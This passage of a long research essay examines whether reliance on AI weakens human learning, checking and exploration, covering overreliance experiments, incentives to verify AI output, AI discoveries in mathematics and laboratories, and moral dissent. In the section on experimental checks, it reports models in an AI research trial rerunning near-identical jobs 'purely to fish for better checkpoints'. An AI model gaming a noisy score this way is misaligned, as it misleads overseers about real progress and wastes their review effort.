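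These results make it plausible that relying on AI for answers weakens people's own learning, and show that the effect depends on how the AI is designed. They don't provide a rate of loss for the simulation, because none of the studies measured how ability changes with each further use. The studies also tested people on problems with known answers, and someone who scores lower on a quiz about a software library might still be good at investigating a fault that nobody has seen before.

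### The share of people who still find things out

Most of this evidence is about how much people publish, but the models depend on h, the share of people who learn individually. For example, programmers facing 100 problems might once have investigated 40 themselves and published 10 of the solutions. If they now publish only one, the 90% drop could mean that they investigate only four problems, or that they still investigate 40 but share fewer of the solutions.

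Both cases are equally bad for a model that learns only from public text, but they are very different for the programmers. If they still investigate 40 problems, they keep their skills and could start publishing again as soon as they had a reason to. If they investigate only four, somebody would first have to do the investigating, and perhaps relearn how.

The data show that programmers now publish far fewer of their problems and solutions, including difficult and novel problems, on what was their main public site. They don't show a similar fall on Reddit or among Wikipedia's editors. No study here measures h itself, before or after AI assistants spread. To measure it, researchers would have to follow a sample of people in their ordinary work and record which questions they investigate, which answers they take from an AI or another person, and where the results end up. Companies that run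 AI assistants could supply some of this data, but their records would miss everything people work out without using an assistant.

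## Whether people check AI answers or try first

People who use AI can follow either hybrid strategy. Critical users ask first and check the answer, while conditional users try first and ask only if they get stuck.

Suppose the programmer maintains a script that adds up a shop's monthly payments, and after a library update the totals are too low. As a critical user, she applies her assistant's fix and compares one month's total with the bank statement. If the two match, she is done within minutes but has learned nothing new that others could use. If they don't, she investigates and finds that the new version of the library leaves out the last day of a date range. Others can use that discovery if she publishes it, and her check has also stopped a bad fix from spreading.

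As a conditional user, she spends the first half hour on the code herself, which gives her practice whether or not she finds the missing day. If she finds it, she can explain the cause to others, though they may already know it. If she doesn't, she can at least tell the assistant what she has ruled out.

### How often people check

Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025. About 75% of those who answered a question about checking AI output said they did it at least some of the time, for instance by comparing the output with other online sources. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites less encouraging surveys, including one by the consultancy EY in which fewer than one in three users verified AI-generated content. The two figures are compatible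 because the first includes people who check only occasionally.

Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, recorded what 12 students did when asked to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems. The instructions did not mention the answers' references. Students often agreed with an answer without opening any source. The click rate on references was highest for ChatGPT, at about 12%, but ChatGPT gave nine or ten references per answer, so students may have opened about one per answer on average.

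Sources can also increase trust without anyone reading them. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people were more confident when an AI answer came with sources. They got better at judging when to rely on the answer only when they verified those sources.

### Who rejects a wrong answer

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 359 people puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. Some worked alone, and the rest could consult a chatbot that randomly gave either the right answer or the tempting one on each puzzle. People working alone got 46% right. Those with the chatbot got 71% right when it was correct and 32% when it was wrong. People who consulted it accepted 80% of its wrong answers. Access to the chatbot also raised average confidence from 65% to 77%.

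In a second experiment, a 30-second limit lowered scores, but people accepted wrong answers about as often as without it. In a third, people who were paid for right answers and told immediately whether each answer was right rejected 42% of the chatbot's errors, compared with 20% in the control group. Shaw and Nave introduced the money and the feedback together, so either could be responsible. Outside the laboratory, feedback is often slow or absent.

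Expertise only partly protects people from wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When a suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists moved about halfway from their first estimate towards the AI's, and further under time pressure.

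People are also less likely to investigate if they don't notice that they lack an answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked people about obscure film details that the study's AI almost always got wrong. In the first of five experiments, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, and people who could consult it declined only 6% of the time. In another, access to AI raised average confidence from 30 to 76 out of 100 and lowered the share of right answers from 28% to 10%. Paying for right answers and charging for wrong ones helped only a little. AI is usually wrong less often than it was on these questions, but the results show that a fluent answer can remove the doubt that would lead people to check it.

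Programmers have an advantage because faulty code often fails visibly. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people a coding agent that sometimes introduced faults. Participants easily noticed faults that made the tests fail, but often missed those that passed, while remaining highly confident. Some ran general checks that could not have exposed the fault, and others saw evidence of it but misread it. The programmer could make a similar mistake, because her comparison with the bank statement will succeed in any month with no payments on the last day.

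### What trying first does

Most experiments on trying first show everybody the AI's answer afterwards, whether or not their own attempt succeeded. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, had 393 people write an essay defending a decision about a civic issue, using a set of conflicting documents. The essay score mainly reflects the number of valid arguments:

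| Access to AI | 10 minutes for the task | 30 minutes for the task |
|---|---|---|
| First third only | 3.8 | 4.5 |
| Throughout | 3.5 | 4.7 |
| Final third only | 1.9 | 5.8 |
| None | 2.8 | 5.8 |

Having AI from the start helped people who had little time, but among people with more time, those who began alone tended to do better. The differences between the groups with more time could be due to chance, however. People who had AI from the start added hardly any arguments in the extra 20 minutes that the AI had not given them. People who worked alone before consulting it wrote essays that were less one-sided than those of people without AI and had about as many arguments.

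The order made less difference for doctors. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) had 70 clinicians diagnose written cases. Those who tried first scored 75% alone and 82% after consulting an AI, while those who saw its opinion first scored 85%. The difference between 82% and 85% was not statistically significant, but those who saw the AI's opinion first did clearly better on the final diagnosis and next steps. The AI alone did at least as well as either group. About 95% of each group said they would use the tool in their daily work, so having to try first did not discourage them. But the clinicians had volunteered for a study of AI and may already have liked it.

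Requiring people to answer before they see the AI's answer doesn't always make them more critical. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reviews experiments in which such rules reduced overreliance more dependably than explanations did. But it cites a 373-participant experiment in which three such measures failed to reduce bias from AI advice about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) compared several such measures in AI-assisted writing and found few significant differences in overreliance.

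The case for trying first is stronger for learning. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), some of the 354 participants had an AI assistant for 12 fraction problems, then lost it without warning. They did worse on the next three problems than people who had worked alone, and gave up more readily. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) summarises a set of trials with 1,222 people, which appears to include this one. The harm occurred mainly among those who asked for solutions instead of hints, but participants chose which to ask for, so this comparison was not randomised.

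An organisation can also keep human and AI judgments separate. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a person and an AI answer independently, and a second person decides when the two disagree. If all three are right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions and err independently, the final answer is right 78% of the time. If the AI is right 90% of the time and the people are still right 70% of the time, the final answer is right only 87% of the time. Using the AI alone would then be more accurate, but keeping the human judgments would keep people in practice.

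### Why reliable AI discourages checking

An individual benefits from checking an answer only if the effort is less than (1 − a)(1 − c), the chance that the answer is wrong times the gain from replacing it. With c = 0.3, that limit is 0.035 for an AI that is right 95% of the time, 0.007 at 99%, and 0.0007 at 99.9%. Reading a source still takes as long as before, so people stop checking as errors become rare, and they lose practice at recognising errors.

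An employer can try paying workers to check AI output, but Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, whose work Knowledge at Wharton summarises, found that this becomes more expensive as AI improves. Suppose a check takes effort worth $1 to the worker and catches any error. If the AI is wrong 5% of the time, checking raises her chance of submitting a correct result by five percentage points, so a bonus for correct results must be at least $20 to make checking worthwhile. At an error rate of 1% the bonus must be at least $100, and at 0.1% at least $1,000. The employer would pay it on nearly every task, including those where the worker only approved a correct answer.

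This condition is the same as for the individual, except that the bonus replaces the gain from a right answer. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove that no payment rule based only on the accuracy of results avoids the problem. More elaborate rules may slow the rise in pay, but pay still grows without limit as errors become rarer. According to Knowledge at Wharton, an employer may therefore rationally delay adopting better AI, accept its occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable system that keeps people alert.

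Yin and colleagues propose planting errors for workers to catch. If an employer inserts a known error into 5% of tasks and pays $20 for each one caught, checking earns a worker $1 per task on average, however reliable the AI is. The planted errors have to look like natural ones, or workers will look only for the planted ones. This could work for a company that reviews thousands of similar documents, but nobody plants errors for a person asking about her own lease or code.

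If the AI is right 99.9% of the time, she usually loses very little by not checking. Other people may lose more, because they get the same wrong answer and the next model may learn from it. Suppose publishing a correction would save 100 people from the error. Including their benefit raises the value of a check from 0.0007 to as much as 0.001 × (0.7 + 100), or about 0.10. The benefit to others is again a learning externality, and it shrinks if somebody else is likely to report the error anyway.

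Less checking can also drive out original work. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) argues that buyers who can't tell careful work from quick AI output will pay the average value of both. If half the articles in a market are worth 1 and half are worth 0.4, each article sells for 0.7. An author whose research costs 0.8 per article then has to stop, even though her articles are worth 1.

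### Making checks cheaper

AI Watchdog cites five experiments with a total of 731 people, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. This fits the condition under which checking is worthwhile.

The kind of help people get affects how well they check AI answers. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) asked people to verify AI answers about documents. Retrieved passages and AI-written explanations both saved time compared with reading the full document, but the explanations led people to accept more wrong answers. Unlike a passage, which brings readers closer to the evidence, an explanation gives them more AI output to judge. For complex questions, the full document may still be best.

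A clearer display doesn't necessarily make people's checks more accurate either. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) designed an interface that listed a task's requirements and an AI agent's assumptions. People using it found errors faster and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate.

Telling people how uncertain an AI is can help them choose which answers to check. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people who saw an uncertainty rating for the whole answer reported searching the internet after 51% of wrong answers and 40% of right ones. Marking individual words produced no such gap. Suppose an AI is right 95% of the time, and warnings appear on a fifth of its answers and cover four fifths of its errors. A flagged answer is then wrong 20% of the time, which raises the highest cost at which checking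 is worthwhile from 0.035 to 0.14. But Elbadry and colleagues found that models' signs of uncertainty barely predict which facts have changed, so warnings may miss the outdated answers that matter most here.

### Whether another AI is an independent check

Asking a second AI takes seconds. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) examines Reddit posts about AI-generated legal advice. One user describes making models "argue with each other" to find mistakes.

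Agreement between two models is stronger evidence when they don't make the same mistakes. Suppose each model is wrong 5% of the time, and they give the same answer whenever both are wrong. If their errors are independent, an answer they agree on is wrong only about 0.3% of the time. If the second model repeats half of the first one's errors, the figure is 2.6%, nearly ten times as high. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) calls correlated errors the most dangerous kind, though it focuses mainly on people who defer to AI. It describes AI as useful for auditing human work because an AI's errors are mostly unrelated to human lapses of attention.

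Two assistants whose training ended before the library update would probably both assume that the last day is included. The programmer would learn nothing about the new version from their agreement, even if they came from different companies. If either of them ran the new version on a payment dated the 31st, the result would be independent evidence, because it would come from the library itself. A second AI trained on the same text can still catch slips in reasoning or arithmetic, but people can't rely on it for facts that the text gets wrong.

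An AI's answer is also less independent when it sees the person's answer first. Everett and colleagues told their AI to analyse each case before considering the doctor's opinion. Even so, its list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases when it had received that opinion, compared with 3% when it had not. A person can therefore get a more independent second opinion by not including her own answer, or another AI's, in the prompt.

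Other people can also supply outside information. About a fifth of the legal posts presented an AI answer and asked Reddit users to assess it. Unlike a private check, a public reply leaves a correction that others can read.

### Which strategy preserves more exploration

Suppose the programmer has 100 questions, and the AI is wrong on five of them because the world has changed. If she tries first every time and always succeeds, she finds all five new answers with 30 units of effort, but 95 of her investigations only repeat what the AI already had right. If she asks first, spends 0.03 units on a perfect check of each answer, and investigates only the errors, she finds the same five with 4.5 units. If her checks catch only half of the errors, she finds two or three with about 3.75 units. Trying first therefore produces more discoveries per person when checks miss errors, but checking produces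 more for the same effort.

This comparison leaves out two advantages of trying first. A person who tries first may find a better solution than the AI's correct one, which a critical user would never look for because the AI's answer passed her check. Trying first also maintains the skill needed to recognise a bad answer and replace it. If critical users gradually lose that skill, they will catch fewer errors and correct fewer of those they catch.

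Few people will try first on every question, since the payoff is 0.70, compared with about 0.955 for asking the AI and checking its answer. But trying first on one question in ten would lower the programmer's average payoff by only about 0.03. Trying first would help most on questions where her checks are weak, such as how to design a new program, because a poor design can pass every test she runs.

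## Whether AI systems' own experiments can replace human exploration

Suppose the programmer's assistant installs the new version of the library, runs it on a payment dated the 31st and finds that the total leaves the payment out. It corrects her script and publishes a report that other assistants can read. No person has investigated, but the answer is as current as if she had found it herself. If AI systems do this routinely, it may not matter that people investigate less, because copiers need an up-to-date source, but not necessarily a human one.

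This argument has four premises:

- AI systems can run the experiments or make the observations that a question requires.
- They can tell success from failure.
- They cover what people would otherwise have explored.
- Their findings reach people in a form that people can use.

All four hold for the missing payment. For the student choosing a profession, all four are doubtful.

### Models of an AI that learns from the world

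Collins and colleagues ran one version of their simulation in which the AI could learn individually as well as copy the population, and tested cases where this individual learning took few resources. When it usually succeeded, the population's level of correct behaviour rose substantially, whether or not the agents were critical learners, who check the AI's answers. When it often failed, the AI kept drawing wrong conclusions, and the level fell unless the agents were critical learners.

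In the running example, let g be the probability that the AI investigates a given question in a period, and suppose that its investigations always succeed. When it doesn't investigate, it copies what people wrote. The share of fresh answers is then g + (1 − g)h, which replaces h in Rogers' formula.

| Chance that the AI investigates (g) | People who still find out | AI's accuracy | Average payoff |
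|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12% | 70% | 0.70 |
| 5% | 8% | 70% | 0.70 |
| 10% | 3% | 70% | 0.70 |
| 25% | 0% | 83% | 0.83 |
| 50% | 0% | 90% | 0.90 |
| 100% | 0% | 95% | 0.95 |

At first the AI's investigations only displace human ones, and nobody gains. People become better off on average only once the AI alone investigates more than 12% of questions per period. By then no one has a reason to learn independently, so the population depends entirely on the AI continuing to investigate.

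Suppose the AI investigates a tenth of the questions, is right only 40% of the time, and passes on all its conclusions. If 12% of people found things out for themselves, the AI's overall accuracy would fall from 70% to 57%. To bring it back to 70%, about 25% of people would have to find things out for themselves, twice as many as if the AI investigated nothing.

Acemoglu and colleagues extend their model to include synthetic data, which AI generates without human effort. In this version, some general knowledge survives even if people make no effort, but the model's other results still hold unless synthetic data can fully replace human effort.

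Even if AI experiments replaced only part of the lost human exploration, people could still be better off than they were without AI, for the same reason that a little human exploration done out of duty could leave them better off. In the earlier example with near-perfect advice, AI experiments would do enough if they produced a tenth of the public information that people used to produce, but not if they produced a fiftieth.

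### The record up to December 2026

AI has advanced furthest in mathematics. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results on ten problems, each of which had seen no progress on its main question for at least a decade. OpenAI estimated that finding all ten solutions would cost about $2,000 in computing at its public prices (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*).

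In October, OpenAI published results on 372 more problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model had attempted about 4,000. It fully solved 63% of the 372 and proved special cases of another 27%. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, so the model was not mainly searching for exceptions to other people's conjectures. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that almost all the results came from a single agent given a single prompt.

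On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers and arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025.

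Expert guidance seems to have mattered little in some of this work. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) quotes Anthropic's account of how an employee who is not a mathematician asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis and left the mathematical choices to the model.

The same survey found a sharp rise in reported security flaws. The developers of OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the traffic on the internet, disclosed 6 flaws in 2025 and 39 by early August 2026. AI had found at least 18 of those 39.

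AI agents have done less well when asked to carry out a whole research project. Owen and Bye's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) gave two models 3,000 hours each of computing on specialised chips to invent a training technique as good as a recent human one they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain after adjustment for its slower training, apparently by adapting older methods, and Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Newer models that probably knew the human method from their training still fell short of it. Kirgis and colleagues' *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) had agents do all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, and the researchers who posed them rejected both results.

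Despite these failures, AI appears to contribute substantially to AI research. The evaluation group METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range of uncertainty as 1.3 to 3 times and reports that AI's own research work probably caused most of the acceleration. Most likely, agents greatly speed up research while people still choose the direction and judge the results. If so, AI makes human exploration more productive but has not yet replaced it.

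To do laboratory science, an AI system needs a way to carry out physical experiments. In 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse described an AI system called Robin that proposed an existing glaucoma drug as a treatment for a common cause of blindness. Robin planned the experiments and analysed the data, but people did the physical work. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5, connected to an automated laboratory, had tested tens of thousands of mixtures for making a protein outside living cells and cut the cost of making it by about 40%. Because a machine can measure how much protein a mixture yields, the AI could learn from every attempt without waiting for a person to judge the result.

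### Why cheap verification matters

Mathematics is unusual because a computer can completely check a proof written in a language such as Lean. The effort of checking, k, is then close to zero, however hard the proof was to find. An AI can therefore attempt thousands of problems and discard its own failures. Leech and colleagues report complete Lean proofs for 42% of the October results.

Suppose an AI attempts 4,000 problems, solves 370 of them, and writes a convincing but wrong proof for each of the rest. If readers catch 90% of the wrong proofs, 363 get through, and about half of the accepted results are false. If a checker catches 99.9%, only about four get through. An AI that fails nine times out of ten is therefore of little use for exploration unless nearly all of its errors are caught.

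A Lean check establishes that the proof fits the formal statement, but someone still has to confirm that the statement expresses the original problem. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, the computer scientists DeMillo and Lipton (2026) consider such specification problems fatal to automated proof. That seems too strong, since a person can usually read a statement much faster than a proof.

Checks are weaker in experimental work. The models that Owen and Bye tested had a numerical score to aim for, but the score varied by chance from run to run. Both models repeated nearly identical runs and kept the best ones, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". If a useless method has a 5% chance of reaching a given score in one run, it has about a 40% chance of reaching it at least once in ten runs. The researchers had to examine every result themselves, so the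 agents saved them less effort than intended.

In 2023, Szymanski and colleagues reported that robots at an automated laboratory in California had made 41 of 58 intended materials in 17 days, with software identifying the products from their X-ray patterns. *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024), by Leeman and colleagues, re-examined the patterns and concluded that none of the materials was new. The software had misidentified most of them, and others already knew how to make the rest. The laboratory had automated its experiments without a reliable way to determine which had succeeded.

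Tests of AI can hide this weakness because their designers also need answers that are easy to check. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a collection of unsolved problems for testing AI, limited to those whose solutions a computer can verify so that nobody has to read each AI proof. Solving such problems is real progress in mathematics, but it gives little indication of how AI would do in a field where experts disagree about what counts as a solution. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tried to test a wider range of work in *We tried to automate Epoch* by giving models their research group's everyday tasks. The best two models scored 65% on average by the standards the group applies to its staff.

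Easy verification doesn't guarantee faster discovery either. The survey of discovery rates covered seven measures of progress in algorithms, including the strength of the chess program Stockfish and the time needed to train a small language model. Anyone can measure these precisely, yet none showed a clear acceleration. Companies may be keeping their best methods secret, or people may have spent much more on looking for security flaws.

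### What AI systems explore

Someone has to decide what an AI investigates. OpenAI's model worked on problems that mathematicians had already found interesting, and it sometimes used their methods. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer recognises one of his own tricks in the solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". The trick replaces one kind of geometric object with another.

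Sauer's example supports both sides. The AI found uses for his technique that he had not seen, so it wasn't just repeating his work. But it relied on a technique that people had spent years developing. An AI that can invent equally useful techniques wouldn't need people to keep supplying them, but the results so far don't establish how often AI can do that.

Exploration also tends to go where successes are easy to count. AI-marked reports account for 15 of the 36 flaws disclosed in the widely used program curl in the first half of 2026, but 12 of those 15 were low severity. Across all software, the number of reported flaws rose by 45% in the first half of the year, while the number that attackers were known to have exploited rose by 10%, according to the security company Vulncheck. Exploitation can lag behind discovery by years, so the gap may narrow, but the count of discoveries probably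 overstates their value.

Coverage may be less of a problem for ordinary questions. A programmer finds out how a library handles dates while working on something else, and an agent that does her work will find out the same way. As agents take over more everyday tasks, they will encounter many of the faults and exceptions that people used to find by accident.

AI systems can only observe what somebody has connected them to. An agent with access to a computer can test software all day, but it can't smell the soil on a farm or notice that a patient is hiding something. It also has to wait as long as a person would to learn whether a student chose the right profession.

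### Learning from machine discoveries

A discovery that stays inside one company or one conversation helps few people. The survey of discovery rates considers it plausible that AI companies are improving their algorithms without publishing how. Even published results can omit much of what the AI learned. Leech and colleagues note that only ten of OpenAI's October results came with the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts, so readers can't see which approaches failed for the rest.

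People can learn a great deal from machines when they have the means and a reason to. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty*, analysed 5.8 million moves made by professional players of the board game Go between 1950 and 2021. After AI programs surpassed the best humans in 2016, the professionals made better moves and more moves that nobody had played before. These new moves were also better than earlier novel moves, so a superior AI seems to have increased human exploration in this case.

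In *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2021), Shin, Kim and Kim found that Go players improved after they gained access to programs that showed how the AI evaluated alternative moves. Seeing the AI's moves in published games had not been enough. Such a program makes independent exploration easier because a player can test her own ideas against it. An assistant that gives a programmer only a finished fix is more like the published games.

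Go players also had a strong incentive to study what the AI had found, because they still compete against each other and a player who ignores it will lose to one who doesn't. djbinder points out that mathematics is different because a theorem stays proved. Working out an old proof again earns a mathematician little credit, even if she learns a lot from it.

A machine's discovery lasts only if each person can pass it on. In *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (2022), Brinkmann, Gezerli and colleagues placed an algorithm in chains of people who learned a planning task from whoever came before them. The person directly after the algorithm did better, but the gain soon disappeared down the chain because people returned to their usual ways of solving the task.

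A later paper, *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries in Human Populations* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025), found that people did preserve a machine's strategy when it was hard to discover alone, possible to learn, and clearly better than the alternatives. Many software fixes meet these conditions, but a long proof may be too hard to learn, at least until somebody simplifies it.

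If everyone can ask the AI again, people don't have to remember discoveries they only want to use. They have more reason to remember them if they need to notice when the AI is wrong or continue without it.

### Discovery and understanding

A person can have the right answer without understanding why it is right. Understanding why lets her judge where the answer stops applying and use the idea on a different problem. Rogers' model does not include this distinction, since a copier who acts correctly gets the full benefit.

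In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, accept that AI can solve major open problems but object to companies using these problems as a benchmark. The Chinese business news outlet 第一财经 explains their reasoning in *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026). Famous problems serve as landmarks, and solving one has usually meant finding a new idea that others then discuss and simplify until students can learn it. Solving a problem is therefore a proxy for understanding, but not if machines can produce solutions without the rest of this process. The medallists also worry about training, because students develop the abilities they need for research by working on problems.

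The October release partly supported the first concern. theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes Melissa Lee of Monash University as saying that a senior colleague tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that he would have rejected it as a journal editor. But other mathematicians, including Sauer, found ideas in the release that they could recognise and admire.

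Clearer writing might not be enough if nobody has a reason to read. The mathematician David Bessis once announced on a slide what he considers his best theorem, without a written proof, hoping that someone would develop it. In *The fall of the theorem economy* (2026), he says this was a mistake because claiming the result had "killed the incentive for anyone to write it up". Hundreds of AI solutions could remove that incentive for hundreds of problems at once. DeMillo and Lipton argue that human attention is the scarce resource, and that posting a proof does not by itself make it part of a community's shared knowledge.

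Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, disagrees. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), he observes that standards of understanding have changed before. The classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry, runs to thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. He expects groups of mathematicians to interpret AI results similarly. This is a good answer to the claim that a proof is worthless unless one person can grasp all of it, but his proposal still needs enough trained people who want to do the interpreting.

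How much is lost if mathematicians don't understand the 372 results depends on what that understanding is for. The computer scientist Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, expects that mathematicians who understood the ideas behind the results could find many new uses for them, some practical. He sees this as a reason to keep human understanding central, unless people are happy to leave understanding and applying the ideas to AI as well. If AI could do both reliably, human understanding would be of practical use only as a safeguard against AI errors.

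For some mathematicians, understanding is the aim itself. Peter Scholze, another Fields medallist, says in an article from Universiteit Leiden (2026) that "the goal of mathematical research is human understanding of mathematics". On this view, no amount of machine discovery can replace human understanding. But this argument doesn't apply to most of the questions people ask AI systems. The programmer, for example, wants correct totals and may be happy never to understand the library.

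### Facts about what people want

An AI can test whether a bridge design will carry a given load, but testing materials won't show whether the people of a town would rather have a bridge or a ferry, because the answer depends on them. The AI has to ask them, observe what they choose, or infer their wishes from what they have said before. In each case people supply the fresh data, however capable the AI is. Copied answers also become outdated, since the wishes of a town's residents can change as they grow older or as some move away.

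Simulating people can only partly replace human exploration. Dong and Yakura's AI imitations of individual writers produced less varied metaphors than the writers themselves, and simulated residents might also miss unusual wishes. Even a perfect simulation of last year's residents would not show what has changed since.

People also often don't know what they want until they have looked into a question. Acemoglu and colleagues give the example of investing. Someone who studies shares and bonds learns how they work, and also recognises her own needs and forms a view of how much risk she is willing to take. If an AI chooses her investments from the start, she may never form that view, and then the AI has no settled preference to discover. If she adopts the AI's suggestion as her own preference, her later choices will seem to confirm that the suggestion was right. Whether moral judgments also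 depend on people in this way is more contested.

An AI that knew enough about the student and about thousands of earlier ones might predict better than she could whether she would like a subject, which would save her the term of evening classes. But its prediction would rest on people who had taken such classes and reported honestly whether they liked them. If everyone relied on the AI's prediction instead of trying a class, there would be no new reports, and the existing ones would become more out of date every year.

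## Moral dissent when people consult AI about right and wrong

A programmer who copies a bad fix often finds out, because her program breaks. A nurse who asks an AI assistant whether to report a colleague's mistake gets no such signal. If the advice contains a moral error that most people share, she may never notice it, and neither may the friends she asks for a second opinion. Reliance on AI could therefore slow moral progress, provided that four things are true:

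1. Prevailing moral views contain errors.
2. Corrections have often begun with people who judged independently of those views.
3. Reliance on AI that reflects prevailing views makes such people fewer, or makes others less likely to hear them.
4. Nothing else supplies the corrections.

### What counts as a moral error

Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. On this view, a whole society can be wrong about slavery, just as it can be wrong about the cause of a disease. The philosopher John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that every age has held opinions that later ages found false or even absurd, so future ages will probably reject some of today's opinions too.

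People who deny that there are moral facts need another account of error. Kitcher offers one in *Moral progress*. He describes "progress from rather than progress to", which means overcoming present problems instead of approaching a known goal. One such problem is exclusion, where a society ignores the complaints of people it oppresses. Another is false consciousness, where the oppressed don't complain because they have adopted their society's judgments.

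In *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson (2023) asks how anyone can tell moral progress from mere change without assuming that the newer view is better. She proposes examining how the change came about. If people changed their norms by learning something, for instance by correcting a bias or trying another way of living, we have reason to think the new norms are better.

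These accounts have different implications for AI. Suppose everyone adopts a more considerate view of farm animals only because the assistant they all use recommends it. A realist would call this progress if the view is true. By Anderson's test, the change is not evidence of progress unless someone, or the AI itself, learned something in the process.

The claim that prevailing moral views contain errors would be false only if "right" meant whatever a society accepts. Under that definition, the earliest abolitionists were wrong about slavery until they persuaded the majority, and few people would agree with that.

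### Benjamin Lay and the Quakers

Mill argued that silencing a dissenter deprives everyone of a truth if she is right, and of the clearer understanding that comes from having to defend their own view if she is wrong. He thought persecution could suppress a truth, but that people would keep rediscovering it until one of the rediscoveries came at a favourable time. For that to happen, there must always be some people who think for themselves. In *Of Individuality as One of the Elements of Well-Being*, the third chapter of *On Liberty*, he extends the argument to conduct and calls for "different experiments of living", so that people can find out in practice what a way of life is worth.

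The Quaker Benjamin Lay is a good case for studying how moral corrections begin. According to Smithsonian magazine's *The “Quaker Comet” Was the Greatest Abolitionist You’ve Never Heard Of*, most Quakers in Philadelphia owned slaves when Lay arrived from England in 1732. Lay, who had been a shepherd, glove-maker and sailor, had also kept a shop in Barbados, where he saw an enslaved man kill himself rather than submit to another whipping. In Philadelphia he befriended Ralph Sandiford, who had published an attack on slavery against the wishes of the Quaker leaders. Sandiford was ill and had moved outside the city, partly to escape his enemies. After Sandiford died in 1733, Lay took up his cause.

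Lay interrupted slave owners whenever they spoke at meetings. One winter he stood at the meetinghouse gate with a bare leg in the snow, and when people worried about his health, he answered that they felt nothing for the slaves who worked half clothed all winter. In 1738, Benjamin Franklin printed Lay's book, which called slave-keeping the greatest sin in the world. Lay had gone straight to Franklin because he knew the committee that vetted Quaker publications would never approve the book. That September, at the region's yearly meeting, he ran a sword through a hollowed-out book containing a bladder of blood-red juice, which spattered the slave owners. The Quakers condemned his book and expelled him. Twenty years later, the yearly meeting began to discipline members who traded slaves, though it permitted slaveholding itself for another 18 years.

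It is hard to say how much of this was Lay's doing. Healey (2018), reviewing Marcus Rediker's biography of Lay, notes that historians now place the famous Quaker abolitionists in a much longer tradition, which some trace back to the earliest Quakers. She also points to research on resistance and abolitionism among African Americans. Other Quakers campaigned very differently, and Bryn Mawr College's *Benjamin Lay* contrasts his tactics with those of the most prominent of them, John Woolman.

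Lay's thinking was also less solitary than the story suggests. He had heard about the slave trade from other sailors, had seen slavery in Barbados, and continued what Sandiford had begun. He judged independently of the prevailing view, but largely because of what he had seen and whom he had listened to.

### Lone thinkers and people with complaints

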